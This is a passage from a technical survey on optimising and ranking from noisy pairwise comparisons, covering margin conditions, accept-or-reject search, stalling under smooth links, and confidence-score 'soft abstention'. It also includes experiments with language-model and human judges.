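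If the learner receives labels for n randomly chosen inputs, noise near the boundary has a moderate effect. The excess error is the error rate above that of the best rule. Massart and Nédélec show in *Risk bounds for statistical learning* that it ranges from order √(V/n) with no margin to about V/n with perfect labels, where V measures the complexity of the candidate rules. With V = 10 and n = 10,000, the two bounds are about 3% and 0.1%, ignoring constants.

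The effect is much larger in active learning, where the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled. The learner can find a threshold by noisy binary search, and the calculation is the same as for the bowl. Under bounded noise, the distance between its estimate and θ falls exponentially with the number of labels T. If β > 0, the search uses most of its labels close to θ, where they are noisiest, and the distance falls as T^(−1/(2β)).

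Choosing the inputs still helps in that case. Before Castro and Nowak's *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning*, no theory had shown whether it helps under unbounded noise. They proved that it does for threshold functions, and that their algorithm is close to the best possible. At β = 1, a distance of order 1/√T gives an excess error of order 1/T, because the learner gets few inputs wrong and the labels of those inputs are nearly coin flips. For random inputs, *Risk Bounds for CART Classifiers under a Margin Condition* (2009) uses the rate n^(−κ/(2κ−1)), which is n^(−2/3) at β = 1.

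Jamieson and colleagues modelled their lower-bound proof on the one in Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* (2008). *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) notes that Castro and Nowak's improvement for thresholds relied on knowing certain parameters of the noise. For their algorithm, Jamieson and colleagues instead borrowed a repeated-voting procedure from other work on active learning, because it adapts to unknown noise. They acknowledge that this procedure uses more votes than necessary and suggest an approach like Castro and Nowak's for practical use.

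## Why accept-or-reject search works under a uniform margin and stalls without one

A simple way to minimise a function using comparisons is to make a small random change, ask the oracle whether the result is better, and keep the change only if the answer is yes. The function doesn't have to be convex. If the oracle has a uniform margin, this search can reach any desired accuracy with small enough steps. Under a smooth link, the search stops making progress at some distance from the minimum, and smaller steps don't bring it closer because they also make the oracle less accurate.

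### One random step, one question

Searches that only compare function values are old. Chen and colleagues mention those of Hooke and Jeeves and of Nelder and Mead, which assume exact comparisons. Noisy-Comparison Random Search, the method of El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues, allows errors and asks one question per round. From the current point θ, each round has three steps:

1. Draw a random direction s, whose d coordinates are independent standard normal numbers.
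2. Ask the oracle once whether θ + αs is better than θ, where α is the step size.
3. Move to θ + αs if the oracle prefers it, and otherwise stay at θ.

In a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all of a random step is at right angles to the gradient. This matters less if the function depends on only a few directions. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues express this as

f(x) = g(Ax),

where A is a matrix with k independent rows, so Ax is a list of k weighted sums of the d parameters. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² + x₃² has k = 2 even if x has a thousand coordinates. A step that leaves both x₁ + x₂ and x₃ unchanged has no effect on f.

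Let Ps be the component of s in the k directions along which f varies. Then f(θ + αs) = f(θ + αPs), so the oracle's answer depends on s only through Ps, and the search behaves like one in k dimensions. In the proof, k replaces d because the average squared length of Ps is k, while that of s is d.

### The proof under a uniform margin

Let Δ = f(θ) − f(θ + αs) be the gap in the candidate's favour. The search lowers f by Δ if it accepts the candidate and by nothing if it stays. An oracle with signal ρ accepts with probability (1 + ρ)/2 when Δ is positive and (1 − ρ)/2 when Δ is negative. In both cases,

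expected decrease = Δ/2 + ρ|Δ|/2.

The first term is what a coin flip would achieve, and the second is what the judge adds. Under uniform-margin noise, ρ is at least 2p, so the judge adds at least p|Δ|.

It remains to average over the random directions. Smoothness implies that Δ differs from −α∇f(θ)·s by at most Lα²‖Ps‖²/2. The product −α∇f(θ)·s is positive as often as negative and averages zero, so the coin-flip term loses at most Lkα²/4. The product's absolute value averages √(2/π)·α‖∇f(θ)‖, or about 0.8α‖∇f(θ)‖, so the judge adds at least √(2/π)·pα‖∇f(θ)‖ − pLkα²/2. Since p is at most 1/2,

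expected decrease ≥ √(2/π)·pα‖∇f(θ)‖ − Lkα²/2.

Halving the step size halves the first term but quarters the second, which is the loss due to curvature. A small enough step therefore makes progress on average wherever the gradient is not zero.

To count comparisons, one adds this inequality over T rounds. The total decrease cannot exceed F, the difference between the starting value and the lowest possible value, so

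average gradient length ≤ (1/p)·√(π/2)·[F/(αT) + Lkα/2].

The best step size is α = √(2F/(LkT)), and the bound then falls to ε after

T = πLFk/(p²ε²)

comparisons. With L = F = 1, k = 5, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 157,000. The bound covers the average over the run, and the search never learns which of its points has the smallest gradient. But a point chosen at random from the run has an expected gradient length of at most ε.

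Although the search never uses A, the step size in this result depends on k. If the user sets α proportional to 1/√T without adjusting for k, the same inequality gives a bound of order k²/(p²ε²). If the user adjusts for d instead, the bound is of order d/(p²ε²), which does not improve when k is small. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues acknowledge that their step sizes depend on problem constants and suggest developing adaptive versions.

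### Experiments on the number of directions

El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues tested how k affects the search on an artificial function of 500 parameters, using an oracle with a uniform margin. They varied k from 5 to 80, started each search where the gradient had length 1, and aimed to reduce that length to 0.1. The search took 898 comparisons at k = 5 and 14,940 at k = 80, so a sixteenfold increase in k multiplied the number of comparisons by about 16.6. They set the step size to 0.8/k, which requires knowing k.

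They also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models, to recognise sentences or questions with the same meaning. Earlier researchers' estimates of k for these tasks ranged from 1,608 for a BERT model with 110 million parameters to 207 for a RoBERTa model with 355 million. For each model and task, the team counted how many rounds the random search needed to exceed the best accuracy that ordinary gradient descent had reached. The search needed fewer rounds when k was smaller, even where the model had more parameters. However, the models with small k also tended to be larger or better pretrained, which may have helped in other ways.

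This experiment tests the effect of k, not near-tie noise. The oracle computed the loss at both points on the same small batch of training examples and reported which was lower. Its only errors came from differences between the batch and the full data. For short steps, averaged over random directions, such an oracle is right with probability 1 − φ/180°, where φ is the angle between the batch's gradient and the true one. At 60° it is right 67% of the time, however short the step. Accuracy can still fall near a stationary point, where the true gradient is small and the batch's gradient is mostly noise, but the experiment did not measure this.

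### The same rule under a smooth link

El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues do not analyse the one-vote rule under a smooth link. The calculation below shows what goes wrong in that case. It is an approximation for short steps, not a published theorem.

Near a tie, a smooth link has signal ρ ≈ 2γ|Δ|. Substituting this into the formula for the expected decrease gives

expected decrease ≈ Δ/2 + γΔ².

For short steps, Δ² averages about α²‖∇f(θ)‖², so the judge adds only γα²‖∇f(θ)‖², whereas under a uniform margin it added an amount proportional to α. Halving the step halves both the gap and the signal. The loss from curvature is also proportional to α², so changing the step size no longer changes whether the judge's contribution exceeds that loss.

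Take f(x) = ½‖x‖² in k dimensions, where the gradient at x is x itself. The coin-flip term loses exactly kα²/4 on average, so

expected change in f ≈ α²(k/4 − γ‖x‖²).

The search's expected progress is zero when ‖x‖² = k/(4γ), which is k for the standard logistic link. With k = 100, the search makes progress at distance 20 from the minimum and stalls at about distance 10, and if it starts at the minimum, it drifts away.

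The table shows the distance from the minimum at which expected progress reaches zero, for k = 100. The uniform-margin judge is right 60% of the time on every pair.

| Step size α | Uniform margin, p = 0.1 | Logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 31 | 10 |
| 0.01 | about 3.1 | 10 |
| 0.001 | about 0.31 | 10 |

The logistic judge does better at the longest step because the gaps are then wide enough for it to be right more than 60% of the time. Shorter steps bring the uniform-margin search closer to the minimum but only slow the logistic search. To halve the difference between ‖x‖² and its stalling value of 100, the logistic search takes about 14,000 comparisons when α = 0.01 and about 1.4 million when α = 0.001.

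At the stall, the error f(x) is k/(8γ), or k/2 for the logistic link. Making the bowl steeper brings the search closer to the minimum but leaves this error unchanged. On the logistic link's scale, a gap of 1 means that the judge is right 73% of the time. When k = 100, the error is 50, which is so large that a judge comparing the stalling point with the minimum would practically never choose wrongly. The search still stalls because it only compares points that are close together.

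For other smooth functions, the search still makes progress on average wherever ‖∇f(θ)‖² exceeds Lk/(4γ), so a user who doesn't need a smaller gradient than that may never notice the stall.

The flatness exponent β determines whether shorter steps help. If the judge's accuracy near a tie is 1/2 + c|Δ|^β, its better-than-chance choices add average progress of order α^(1+β) per step of length α, while curvature reduces progress by order α². For β below 1, shorter steps bring the search closer to the minimum, though more slowly than under a uniform margin. At β = 1, step length makes no difference to how close the search gets. At β = 2, a step ten times shorter makes the search stall about twice as far from the minimum.

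### A sampler instead of an optimiser

For the logistic link, a result from statistics confirms the calculation exactly. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples from a probability distribution by proposing random moves and accepting some of them. Under Barker's rule, the chance of moving from x to a proposed point y is

π(y) / (π(x) + π(y)),

where π is the density of the distribution. If proposals are symmetric, meaning that a move from x to y is as likely to be proposed as the reverse, the chain eventually visits each region in proportion to its probability under π.

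When π(x) is proportional to e^(−f(x)), Barker's rule accepts moves with the same probability as the standard logistic judge, so the one-vote search is the sampling algorithm and never settles on the lowest point. For f(x) = ½‖x‖², π is the standard normal distribution, so ‖x‖² averages exactly k under π at any step size. For a logistic link with slope γ, π is proportional to e^(−4γf(x)) and the average is k/(4γ), as in the calculation above.

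Psychologists have used this equivalence deliberately. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths taught participants to recognise fish from a fish farm, whose heights followed a normal distribution. In each later trial, participants saw the current fish and a randomly altered one, and chose which came from the farm. The chosen fish became the current one for the next trial. The heights kept varying, and varied more for participants who had learned a wider distribution. If the procedure found the best example, the heights would have settled near the farm's average. The average height was close to the learned average, but the spread tended to be too large.

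Sanborn and Griffiths excluded ten of the fifty participants, eight of them because their sequences of choices, started from different heights, never crossed. The results therefore describe only people for whom the method appeared to converge.

AI models can take the participant's place. In *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between generated images that differed in one feature. A model might be asked which face looked more trustworthy. Each sequence ran for 2,000 choices. The failure to settle was an advantage because they wanted the whole range of images that a model associates with a word. The results can be read as samples from e^(utility) only if the model's choices follow the Bradley–Terry link, at least for images that differ in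 one feature.

Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020), in *Gibbs Sampling with People*, describe how such a sampler becomes an optimiser as the judge's noise goes to zero. They also note that some noise helps exploration, because a search that accepts only improvements can get stuck in a poor local minimum. In one experiment, people adjusted a slider to find the colour that best matched a word such as "lavender". Averaging ten people's answers at each step produced colours that other participants rated as better matches.

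### Keep-if-better loops

Developers use a similar rule to improve AI agents automatically. A program proposes a change to the agent's instructions or code, tests both versions, and keeps the new one if it scores higher. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates how small a difference such a test can detect. With n test items, the noise in the measured difference is about √(v/n), where v is the variance per item and ranged from roughly 0.03 to 0.2 in the paper's experiments. With v = 0.1 and n = 100, the noise is about 3 percentage points. The test is in effect a Thurstone judge, so when the true difference is much smaller than that, noise largely decides which version is kept.

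*PACE* (2026) measured the consequences for self-modifying agents. The keep-if-better rule accepted an average of 13.3 to 20.7 changes per run, and a later check without sampling randomness found that 72% to 100% of them were not real improvements. Rules that required statistical evidence accepted fewer than one change per run. On the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), the unjustified changes lowered accuracy on new tasks by 4.9 percentage points. The largest model tested (3 billion) showed no net harm, even though every accepted change failed the check.

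These agents choose their changes instead of drawing random directions, so the formula k/(4γ) doesn't predict where they would stall. But they share the underlying problem that a rule accepting any apparent improvement also accepts many changes that make no difference or do harm.

### What removes the stall

Replacing each vote with a majority of N votes makes the link steeper, and the value of ‖x‖² at which the search stalls falls in proportion to 1/√N. With 151 votes per comparison, k = 100 and short steps, the logistic search stalls at a distance of about 3.2 instead of 10. The search still stalls with any fixed number of hard votes, so N has to grow with the accuracy required. Confidence-weighted votes reduce the number needed.

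Another solution is to choose the step length independently of the distance between the compared points. Suppose the search compares θ + hs with θ − hs, then moves a distance proportional to η towards the winner. The expected progress is about 4γhη‖∇f(θ)‖², and the loss from curvature is at most Lkη²/2. With h fixed, a smaller η reduces the loss faster than the progress, as under a uniform margin. This is why Saha and colleagues' single-vote method for convex functions can work with a smooth link. Estimating the gradient from many comparisons relies on the same separation.

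Wang, Wang and Johansson (2025), in *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons*, study a method that also separates the two lengths. It compares θ with a nearby point, using a separate noisy evaluation of each, and always moves, either towards that point or directly away from it. Their upper bound on the average gradient levels off at a value set by the noise, however many comparisons the method makes. The bound does not prove that the method stalls, because the method's errors may average out over many short steps. If they do, a better proof could lower the bound.

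The stall also disappears if the noise fades quickly enough near the minimum. Evolution strategies, which generate random candidates and keep those that appear best, also stall when the noise in each evaluation stays constant. For strategies that converge quickly without noise, Cauwet (2014), in *Noisy Optimization*, proves that a fixed number of repeated evaluations is enough if the variance of the noise falls faster than the square of the error f(x) − f(x*). If the variance falls exactly as the square, and the steps shrink in proportion to the distance from the minimum, the noise and the gaps shrink together, so the judge's accuracy stays roughly constant, which amounts to a uniform margin.

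Cauwet gives the example of a control policy that always succeeds at its best setting, so repeated trials there have no variance. But when the success rate is near 100%, the variance is roughly equal to the failure rate, so it falls only in proportion to the error, which is too slow for the theorem to apply.

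## How soft abstention reduces the number of votes needed

A judge that must pick a winner between two items it can't tell apart votes at random, and most of the votes on a near tie serve only to average out this randomness. Under soft abstention, the judge gives a score close to zero instead. The number of votes needed to settle a pair then grows as 1/ρ rather than 1/ρ², where ρ is the signal. In accept-or-reject search, this lowers the total from order k³/ε⁶ to order k²/ε⁴. But not every judge that reports its confidence achieves this reduction. Under Thurstone's model of noisy impressions, even a calibrated judge may save only a third of the votes.

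### Two conditions on a confidence score

El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues let the oracle return a confidence score R between −1 and +1, whose sign is the preference and whose size is the confidence. The aligned score is |R| when the oracle prefers the better item and −|R| when it prefers the worse one. For every pair with a nonzero gap, their model requires

average aligned score ≥ ρ(|Δ|),

average of R² ≤ C · ρ(|Δ|),

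where C ≥ 1 is the same for all pairs. The function ρ is zero at a tie, never decreases as the gap grows, and is at least proportional to the gap when the gap is small. The signal of a smooth link, 2σ(|Δ|) − 1, has all three properties. Near a tie it is about 2γ|Δ|, so it is at least γ|Δ| for every gap up to some limit r.

The first condition also makes sense for hard votes, whose average aligned score is the signal. The second is the one that describes soft abstention. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average m reaches t or more with probability at most m/t. Applying this to R² gives

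probability that |R| ≥ η is at most Cρ/η².

With C = 1 and the signal of the standard logistic link, the judge can report a confidence of 0.5 or more on at most 20% of questions when the gap is 0.1, and on at most 2% when the gap is 0.01. When the gap is 1, the bound is above 100%, so it doesn't restrict the judge.

Hard votes near a tie violate the second condition. Their square is always 1, so the condition would require ρ ≥ 1/C, and for any C some pairs are too close to satisfy that. Under uniform-margin noise, hard votes satisfy the condition with C = 1/(2p) for every untied pair, because the signal never falls below 2p.

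Learning theorists use a condition of the same form, which *Fast rates in statistical and online learning* (2015) calls the Bernstein condition and credits to Bartlett and Mendelson. It limits the mean square of a classifier's excess loss to a multiple of a power of the mean excess loss, and the power determines how quickly the error falls as data accumulate. The confidence oracle's second condition corresponds to a power of 1, the most favourable case.

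### From 1/ρ² to 1/ρ

Suppose an algorithm asks about the same pair N times, adds up the scores and picks the item the total favours. It can be wrong only if the aligned scores add up to zero or less. If the aligned scores have mean μ, their expected total is Nμ, so an error requires the actual total to fall short of this by at least Nμ.

The earlier bound for hard votes came from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of the scores. Bernstein's inequality also uses their variance. If independent quantities each stay within b of their average and have total variance V, their sum falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most

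exp( −t² / (2V + 2bt/3) ).

Here t = Nμ, and b = 2 because the scores and their average both lie between −1 and 1. The variance of a score never exceeds its mean square, so V is at most NCρ. Substituting these gives an exponent of −Nμ² / (2Cρ + 4μ/3). The bound is weakest when μ is as small as the first condition allows, so one can set μ = ρ. One factor of ρ then cancels:

probability of a wrong total ≤ exp( −Nρ / (2C + 4/3) ).

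For an error probability of at most δ, it is enough to collect

N = (2C + 4/3) · ln(1/δ) / ρ

scores. With C = 1 and 95% certainty, that is about 22, 200 and 2,000 at logistic gaps of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, whereas the bound for hard votes gave 29, 2,400 and 240,000.

Soft abstention reduces the number of votes needed because the average confidence score fluctuates less than the average hard vote when items are close. Near a tie, the average of N hard votes fluctuates by about 1/√N, however close the items are, so N must exceed 1/ρ² before a signal of ρ exceeds the fluctuations. The average of N confidence scores fluctuates by at most √(Cρ/N), which drops below ρ once N exceeds C/ρ. The new bound is no improvement on wide gaps. At a gap of 3, it requires 12 scores, while 8 hard votes suffice. However, Hoeffding's inequality also applies to confidence scores, so one can always use the smaller bound.

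The same arithmetic applies to ranking. Sorting n evenly spaced items takes on the order of n³ hard votes, ignoring logarithms, because neighbours have a signal of about 1/n. With soft abstention, which needs 1/ρ votes per pair, the total falls to about n².

A program can't obtain the saving by averaging hard votes, so the judge has to provide the extra information. The average of M hard votes is a number between −1 and 1 with the right mean, but its mean square is ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/M. To reduce that to a fixed multiple of ρ, M has to be about 1/ρ. The algorithm needs about 1/ρ such scores, so the total is again about 1/ρ² votes. When the link is known, Chayti and colleagues can estimate the gap itself from hard votes, but the variance of their estimate does not go to zero at a tie either.

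### A judge who sometimes declines to answer

Consider a judge who answers with probability a, which depends on the gap, and otherwise says nothing, which counts as a score of 0. When it answers, it gives a hard vote that is right with probability c. The average aligned score is a(2c − 1) and the mean square is a, so both conditions hold with

ρ = a(2c − 1) and C = 1/(2c − 1).

If c is the same at every gap, C is too, and only the rate of answering has to fall near a tie. With c = 0.9, C is 1.25.

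A test suite can behave like this. Suppose two versions of a program give equally good results on 93.75% of inputs, and on the rest the better version wins nine times in ten. One randomly chosen input is then one question to a judge with a = 0.0625 and c = 0.9, and the signal is 0.05. By the bound, 230 inputs are enough for 95% certainty, of which about 14 will show a difference. (A direct calculation gives about 75 inputs.)

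If a coin flip decides the winner whenever the two results are equally good, the verdict is right 52.5% of the time, the same rate as a logistic judge at a gap of 0.1, and the bound rises to 2,400 votes. The coin flips make up 94% of the votes and add no information.

Abstention restores a uniform margin of p = c − 1/2 among the remaining verdicts, or 0.4 in the example. By the majority-vote bound, ten such verdicts are enough for 95% certainty, whatever the gap. The gap affects only the number of questions needed to collect them, which is 1/a per answer.

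Soft abstention gives the full saving only if the judge's accuracy on the questions it answers stays well above one half. If accuracy falls along with the rate of answering, C has no finite value and the saving is smaller. For example, a judge could also reach a signal of 0.05 by answering 22% of questions and getting 61% of those right. Bernstein's inequality then gives about 620 questions, compared with 200 for C = 1 and 2,400 for hard votes.

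*Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles* (2018) studies an earlier model of this type, in which the oracle either answers correctly or returns a question mark. This is the case c = 1, where C is also 1 and a single answer settles the pair. The paper uses this oracle to search a collection of objects by comparisons, and leaves oracles that can answer wrongly to future work.

### Labellers who abstain

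Abstention has a similar effect in active learning. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) considers a labeller who may give a wrong label or decline to give one. In the simplest version, the learner again must locate the threshold θ where the correct label changes, here to within ε.

Two labellers can be equally uninformative near the threshold θ but require different numbers of queries. At distance x from θ, the first always answers, but with probability 1 − x^β its label is a coin flip. The second abstains with probability 1 − x^β and is otherwise always right. Ignoring logarithms, the best possible number of queries is of order ε^(−2β) for the first labeller and ε^(−β) for the second. With β = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 queries against 100, up to constants. Both labellers have signal ρ = x^β, and the number of queries again scales as 1/ρ² for the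 first and 1/ρ for the second.

Yan and colleagues also use the abstentions to find the threshold, θ. If the labeller abstains more often the closer an input is to θ, the learner can look for where answers become rare. Their algorithm keeps an interval that should contain θ and queries the points one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way along it. If the labeller answers significantly more often at the first point than at the middle one, θ must be nearer the middle point than the first, and the algorithm discards the leftmost quarter. It runs the ordinary test on the labels at the same time and acts on whichever result becomes clear first.

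Comparing answering rates can work even when the labels carry almost no signal. Suppose the labeller answers with probability x^α, and its answers have a signal of only x^β. An algorithm that relies on the labels needs on the order of ε^(−α−2β) queries, because it must collect enough answers to average out their noise. One that compares answering rates needs only on the order of ε^(−α). At α = β = 1 and ε = 0.01, these are a million and 100. Variance also explains this result. When answers are rare, the variance of their number is roughly equal to its mean, so a difference in answering rates is easier to detect near the threshold than a difference of the same size between two labels.

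The algorithm does not need to know α or β in advance, but the abstention rate has to change with distance. In one of the paper's examples, the labeller declines 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. If θ lies in that range, the abstentions don't help to locate it any further, so the learner has to rely on the noisy labels.

Frequent abstention in a comparison shows that the two items are close, but not which one is better. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues' method does not use this information about closeness, because it uses only the sign of the total score.

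### Which judges satisfy the second condition

To connect their model to the usual links, El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues define a score directly from the link:

R = 2σ(Δ) − 1.

Its size is exactly the signal ρ, so its mean square is ρ². Since ρ² is at most ρ, both conditions hold with C = 1. This has been checked for the logistic, normal and arctangent links.

However, this score contains no noise. The same pair always gets the same score, with the correct sign, so one question settles any pair, however close. At a gap of 0.01 the Bernstein bound requires 2,000 questions, but the other 1,999 would return the same answer as the first. If the link is known, the score also determines the size of the gap, Δ. A judge who gave such scores would be reporting differences in function value and would be far more informative than a comparison oracle. An ordinary Bradley–Terry judge casts hard votes,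 so it violates the second condition.

A more realistic judge would base its confidence on the same noisy impression as its preference. Suppose it perceives the gap with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, so that its hard votes follow the link Φ(Δ). If all gaps are equally likely beforehand, a judge that perceives a gap of g should be Φ(g) confident that the first item is better, which gives a score of 2Φ(g) − 1. This judge is calibrated, so it is right on 80% of the pairs on which it is 80% confident.

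It still violates the second condition. At an exact tie, g is a standard normal number, so the scores are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and their mean square is 1/3 instead of zero. For small gaps, the average aligned score is about Δ/√π, compared with about Δ√(2/π) for hard votes. The number of questions needed is proportional to the mean square divided by the squared average, which is π/(3Δ²) for the scores and π/(2Δ²) for hard votes. Reporting confidence therefore reduces the number of questions by a third at small gaps, but the number still grows as 1/Δ².

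No other way of turning a single impression into a score would satisfy both conditions. The same impressions occur at a tie and at a small gap, with slightly different frequencies. A score whose mean square vanishes at a tie would have to be zero for practically every impression, and therefore at other gaps too. Even if the judge reported g itself, the saving over hard votes would be only 36%.

The second condition is thus an assumption about how the judge's errors arise, not just about honest reporting. It fits a judge who looks for a decisive difference and usually finds none when the items are close, as with the test suite. Someone comparing two lights of nearly equal brightness doesn't meet it, because their impression is wrong about as often as it is right and they can't tell when it is wrong.

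### Accept-or-reject search with confidence scores

The search that stalled under a smooth link can use these scores with only one change: it requests N comparisons for each candidate θ + αs instead of one, and moves to the candidate only if the total score favours it.

El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues split each round's progress into what a perfect judge would achieve and what wrong decisions take away. As before, f has smoothness constant L and varies along only k directions. A perfect judge would lower f on average by at least

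α‖∇f(θ)‖/√(2π) − Lkα²/2.

A wrong decision on a pair with gap Δ costs |Δ|, either because the search accepts a worse point or because it misses an improvement. For gaps up to r, the signal is at least γ|Δ|, so the expected cost is at most

|Δ| · exp( −Nγ|Δ| / (2C + 4/3) ).

The expected loss from a wrong decision is small for very close pairs, because little is lost when the search is wrong, and for wider pairs, because the search is rarely wrong. It is largest at |Δ| = (2C + 4/3)/(γN), where it equals (2C + 4/3)/(eγN). With C = 1, a slope of γ = 1/4 and N = 1,000, the worst gap is about 0.013 and the expected loss there is about 0.005. Gaps wider than r add an amount that shrinks exponentially with N, so the total loss from wrong decisions is of order 1/N per round.

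The rest is a matter of balancing the three terms. While the gradient is longer than ε, a step size proportional to ε/(Lk) keeps the curvature term below the first one and leaves progress of order ε²/(Lk) per round. The loss from wrong decisions must be smaller than that, so N has to be of order Lk/ε². The number of rounds is the total possible decrease F divided by the progress per round, which is of order LkF/ε². Multiplying the two gives

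order L²k²F/ε⁴ questions in total.

Under a uniform margin, the search needed on the order of k/ε² comparisons. The extra factor of k/ε² is the number of questions per round.

With hard votes, the same argument gives a larger total. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues don't work through this case, but it only requires replacing the Bernstein bound with exp(−Nρ²/2). The expected loss from a wrong decision is then at most |Δ| · exp(−Nγ²Δ²/2), whose maximum over Δ is 1/(γ√(eN)). This loss shrinks only as 1/√N, so keeping it below ε²/k requires N of order k²/ε⁴. The table leaves out L, F, C and γ.

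| | Confidence scores | Hard votes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest expected loss per round on small gaps | 1/N | 1/√N |
| Questions per round | k/ε² | k²/ε⁴ |
| Rounds | k/ε² | k/ε² |
| Total | k²/ε⁴ | k³/ε⁶ |

Both results are upper bounds for one method, so they do not show that hard votes require k³/ε⁶ comparisons. Chen and colleagues use hard votes in many random directions to estimate the gradient, without trying to settle each pair. Their method needs an average of order d²/ε⁶ comparisons to bring γ‖∇f‖ down to ε. When the function varies in every direction (k = d), this bound is smaller than the one for majority voting by a factor of d. When the function varies along only a few directions, majority voting has the better bound. For example, if d = 500 and k = 5, k³ is 125 and d² is 250,000.

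### Two experiments

El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues repeated their experiment on the artificial 500-parameter function, this time with confidence scores. The target was again ε = 0.1. Each round used k/ε² questions, as the theory suggests, so there were 500 per round for k = 5 and 8,000 for k = 80.

| k | Comparisons, uniform margin | Rounds, confidence scores | Questions, confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
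| 5 | 898 | 340 | 170,000 |
| 10 | 1,780 | 695 | 695,000 |
| 20 | 3,620 | 1,346 | 2,691,000 |
| 40 | 7,414 | 2,687 | 10,748,000 |
| 80 | 14,940 | 5,414 | 43,312,000 |

From the first row to the last, k grows by a factor of 16 and the number of questions by a factor of 255, which is close to 16². One of those two factors of 16 follows from the design, because the experimenters set the number of questions per round in proportion to k. The experiment tests whether the number of rounds also grows in proportion to k, and it does. It doesn't test the factor of 1/ε⁴, because the accuracy target stayed at 0.1.

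The search took fewer rounds with confidence scores than with a uniform margin, presumably because the total of hundreds of scores is seldom wrong. But it used about 190 times as many questions at k = 5 and 2,900 times as many at k = 80. El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues caution that they meant the experiment to check the predicted growth with k, not to compare the practical efficiency of the two approaches. Asking a fixed number of questions per round can be very wasteful. With the noise-free score 2σ(Δ) − 1, for instance, one question per round would produce the same decisions as 500, so a run of 340 rounds would take 340 questions.

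The constants in the proof are even more conservative. For k = 5, ε = 0.1, L = F = C = 1 and a slope of 1/4, they require about 85,000 rounds of 416,000 questions each, or about 35 billion questions in total. The theorem therefore shows how the number of questions grows, but it isn't useful for choosing N in practice.

Their second experiment used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, on six tasks that involved making simulated bodies move. A simulated expert compared recorded attempts and gave a preference and a confidence, which was calculated by applying the logistic link to the difference in the attempts' true rewards. The expert also had some of the human failings that *B-Pref* simulates, such as making occasional mistakes and giving too much weight to the end of an attempt.

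El Bakkali El Kadi and colleagues compared their search with three other methods under the same budget of queries. The first fits a reward model to the preferences and trains the program to score well on it, the second adjusts the program directly from the preferences without a reward model, and the third estimates a gradient from the preferences. The first two also used the expert's confidence. They found the search competitive with the other methods across 600 rounds of training with 64 attempts each, repeated with five random seeds.

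This suggests that a simple accept-or-reject rule can work on problems outside the theory, since nobody had shown that the rewards in these tasks vary along only a few directions. But it is weak evidence that soft abstention helps, because the expert's confidence was derived from the true rewards, which guaranteed that it would drop near ties, and the comparison did not include a version of the search that used hard votes.

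## Whether real judges lower their confidence near ties

People and language models tend to report less confidence, or declare more ties, when two items are close. For this to count as soft abstention, the average squared score must shrink at least in proportion to the signal, all the way down to a tie. The few studies that sort a judge's confidence by gap suggest that most judges remain too confident on close pairs. Language models that are allowed to answer "tie" come closest to soft abstention, although some prompts make them declare ties on pairs with a clear difference.

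### Calibration does not guarantee soft abstention

A judge is calibrated if its accuracy matches its confidence, which one tests by grouping pairs by confidence. The mean-square condition concerns pairs with the same gap instead, and at every gap it requires

C ≥ (average of R²) / (average aligned score).

When a calibrated judge gives a score of size |R|, it is right with probability (1 + |R|)/2, so its aligned score averages R². The ratio over all its pairs is therefore exactly 1, but it can be below 1 on clear pairs and far above 1 on close ones. For the calibrated judge with a single normally distributed impression, the ratio near a tie is about 0.59/Δ, or 5.9 at a gap of 0.1 and 59 at a gap of 0.01.

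The bound fails when a judge is overconfident on close pairs. Suppose a judge's answers follow the logistic curve, but it claims to be 95% sure of every answer, so its scores are always +0.9 or −0.9. At a gap of 0.1, its aligned score averages 0.045 and its squared score is 0.81, a ratio of 18. At a gap of 0.01, the ratio is 180, and it keeps growing without limit as the gap shrinks, so no finite C works. Because all the scores have the same size, adding them up is no better than counting hard votes.

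A judge that declares ties on clear pairs can still satisfy the bound, but its answers carry less signal. Suppose a judge declares a tie half the time and is otherwise always right. Its squared score and its aligned score both average 1/2, so C = 1 is enough. Because its signal is halved, settling the pair takes about twice as many questions. If the judge is deterministic and returns a tie on a pair, repeating the question will never settle that pair.

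Recalibration uses labelled pairs to replace each confidence score with a more accurate one. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant does not change a vote's outcome, because the total keeps its sign. Recalibration reduces the number of votes needed only if it shrinks the scores on close pairs more than those on clear pairs, which requires the original scores to differ between the two. It also cannot turn a tie back into a preference unless the judge gives some indication of which item it leaned towards.

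### Strength ratings and ties from people

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested whether annotators' strength ratings in HelpSteer3 predict another annotator's choice. They held out one annotator's vote at a time and kept the cases in which the remaining annotators all preferred the same response. When the remaining annotators' preference was weak (at most 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3), the held-out annotator agreed with them on 96.35% of 3,236 votes. When their preference was stronger, the held-out annotator agreed on all 3,929.

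Every disagreement involved a weak preference, though most weak preferences were still reproducible. Requiring unanimity probably removed many of the closest pairs, where overconfidence would do the most harm. Khorasani and colleagues note that the test does not establish calibration.

Ties are a coarser kind of confidence score. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. It found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes. The median was 21.1% for closely matched pairs, where the margin in the decisive votes was at most 0.1.

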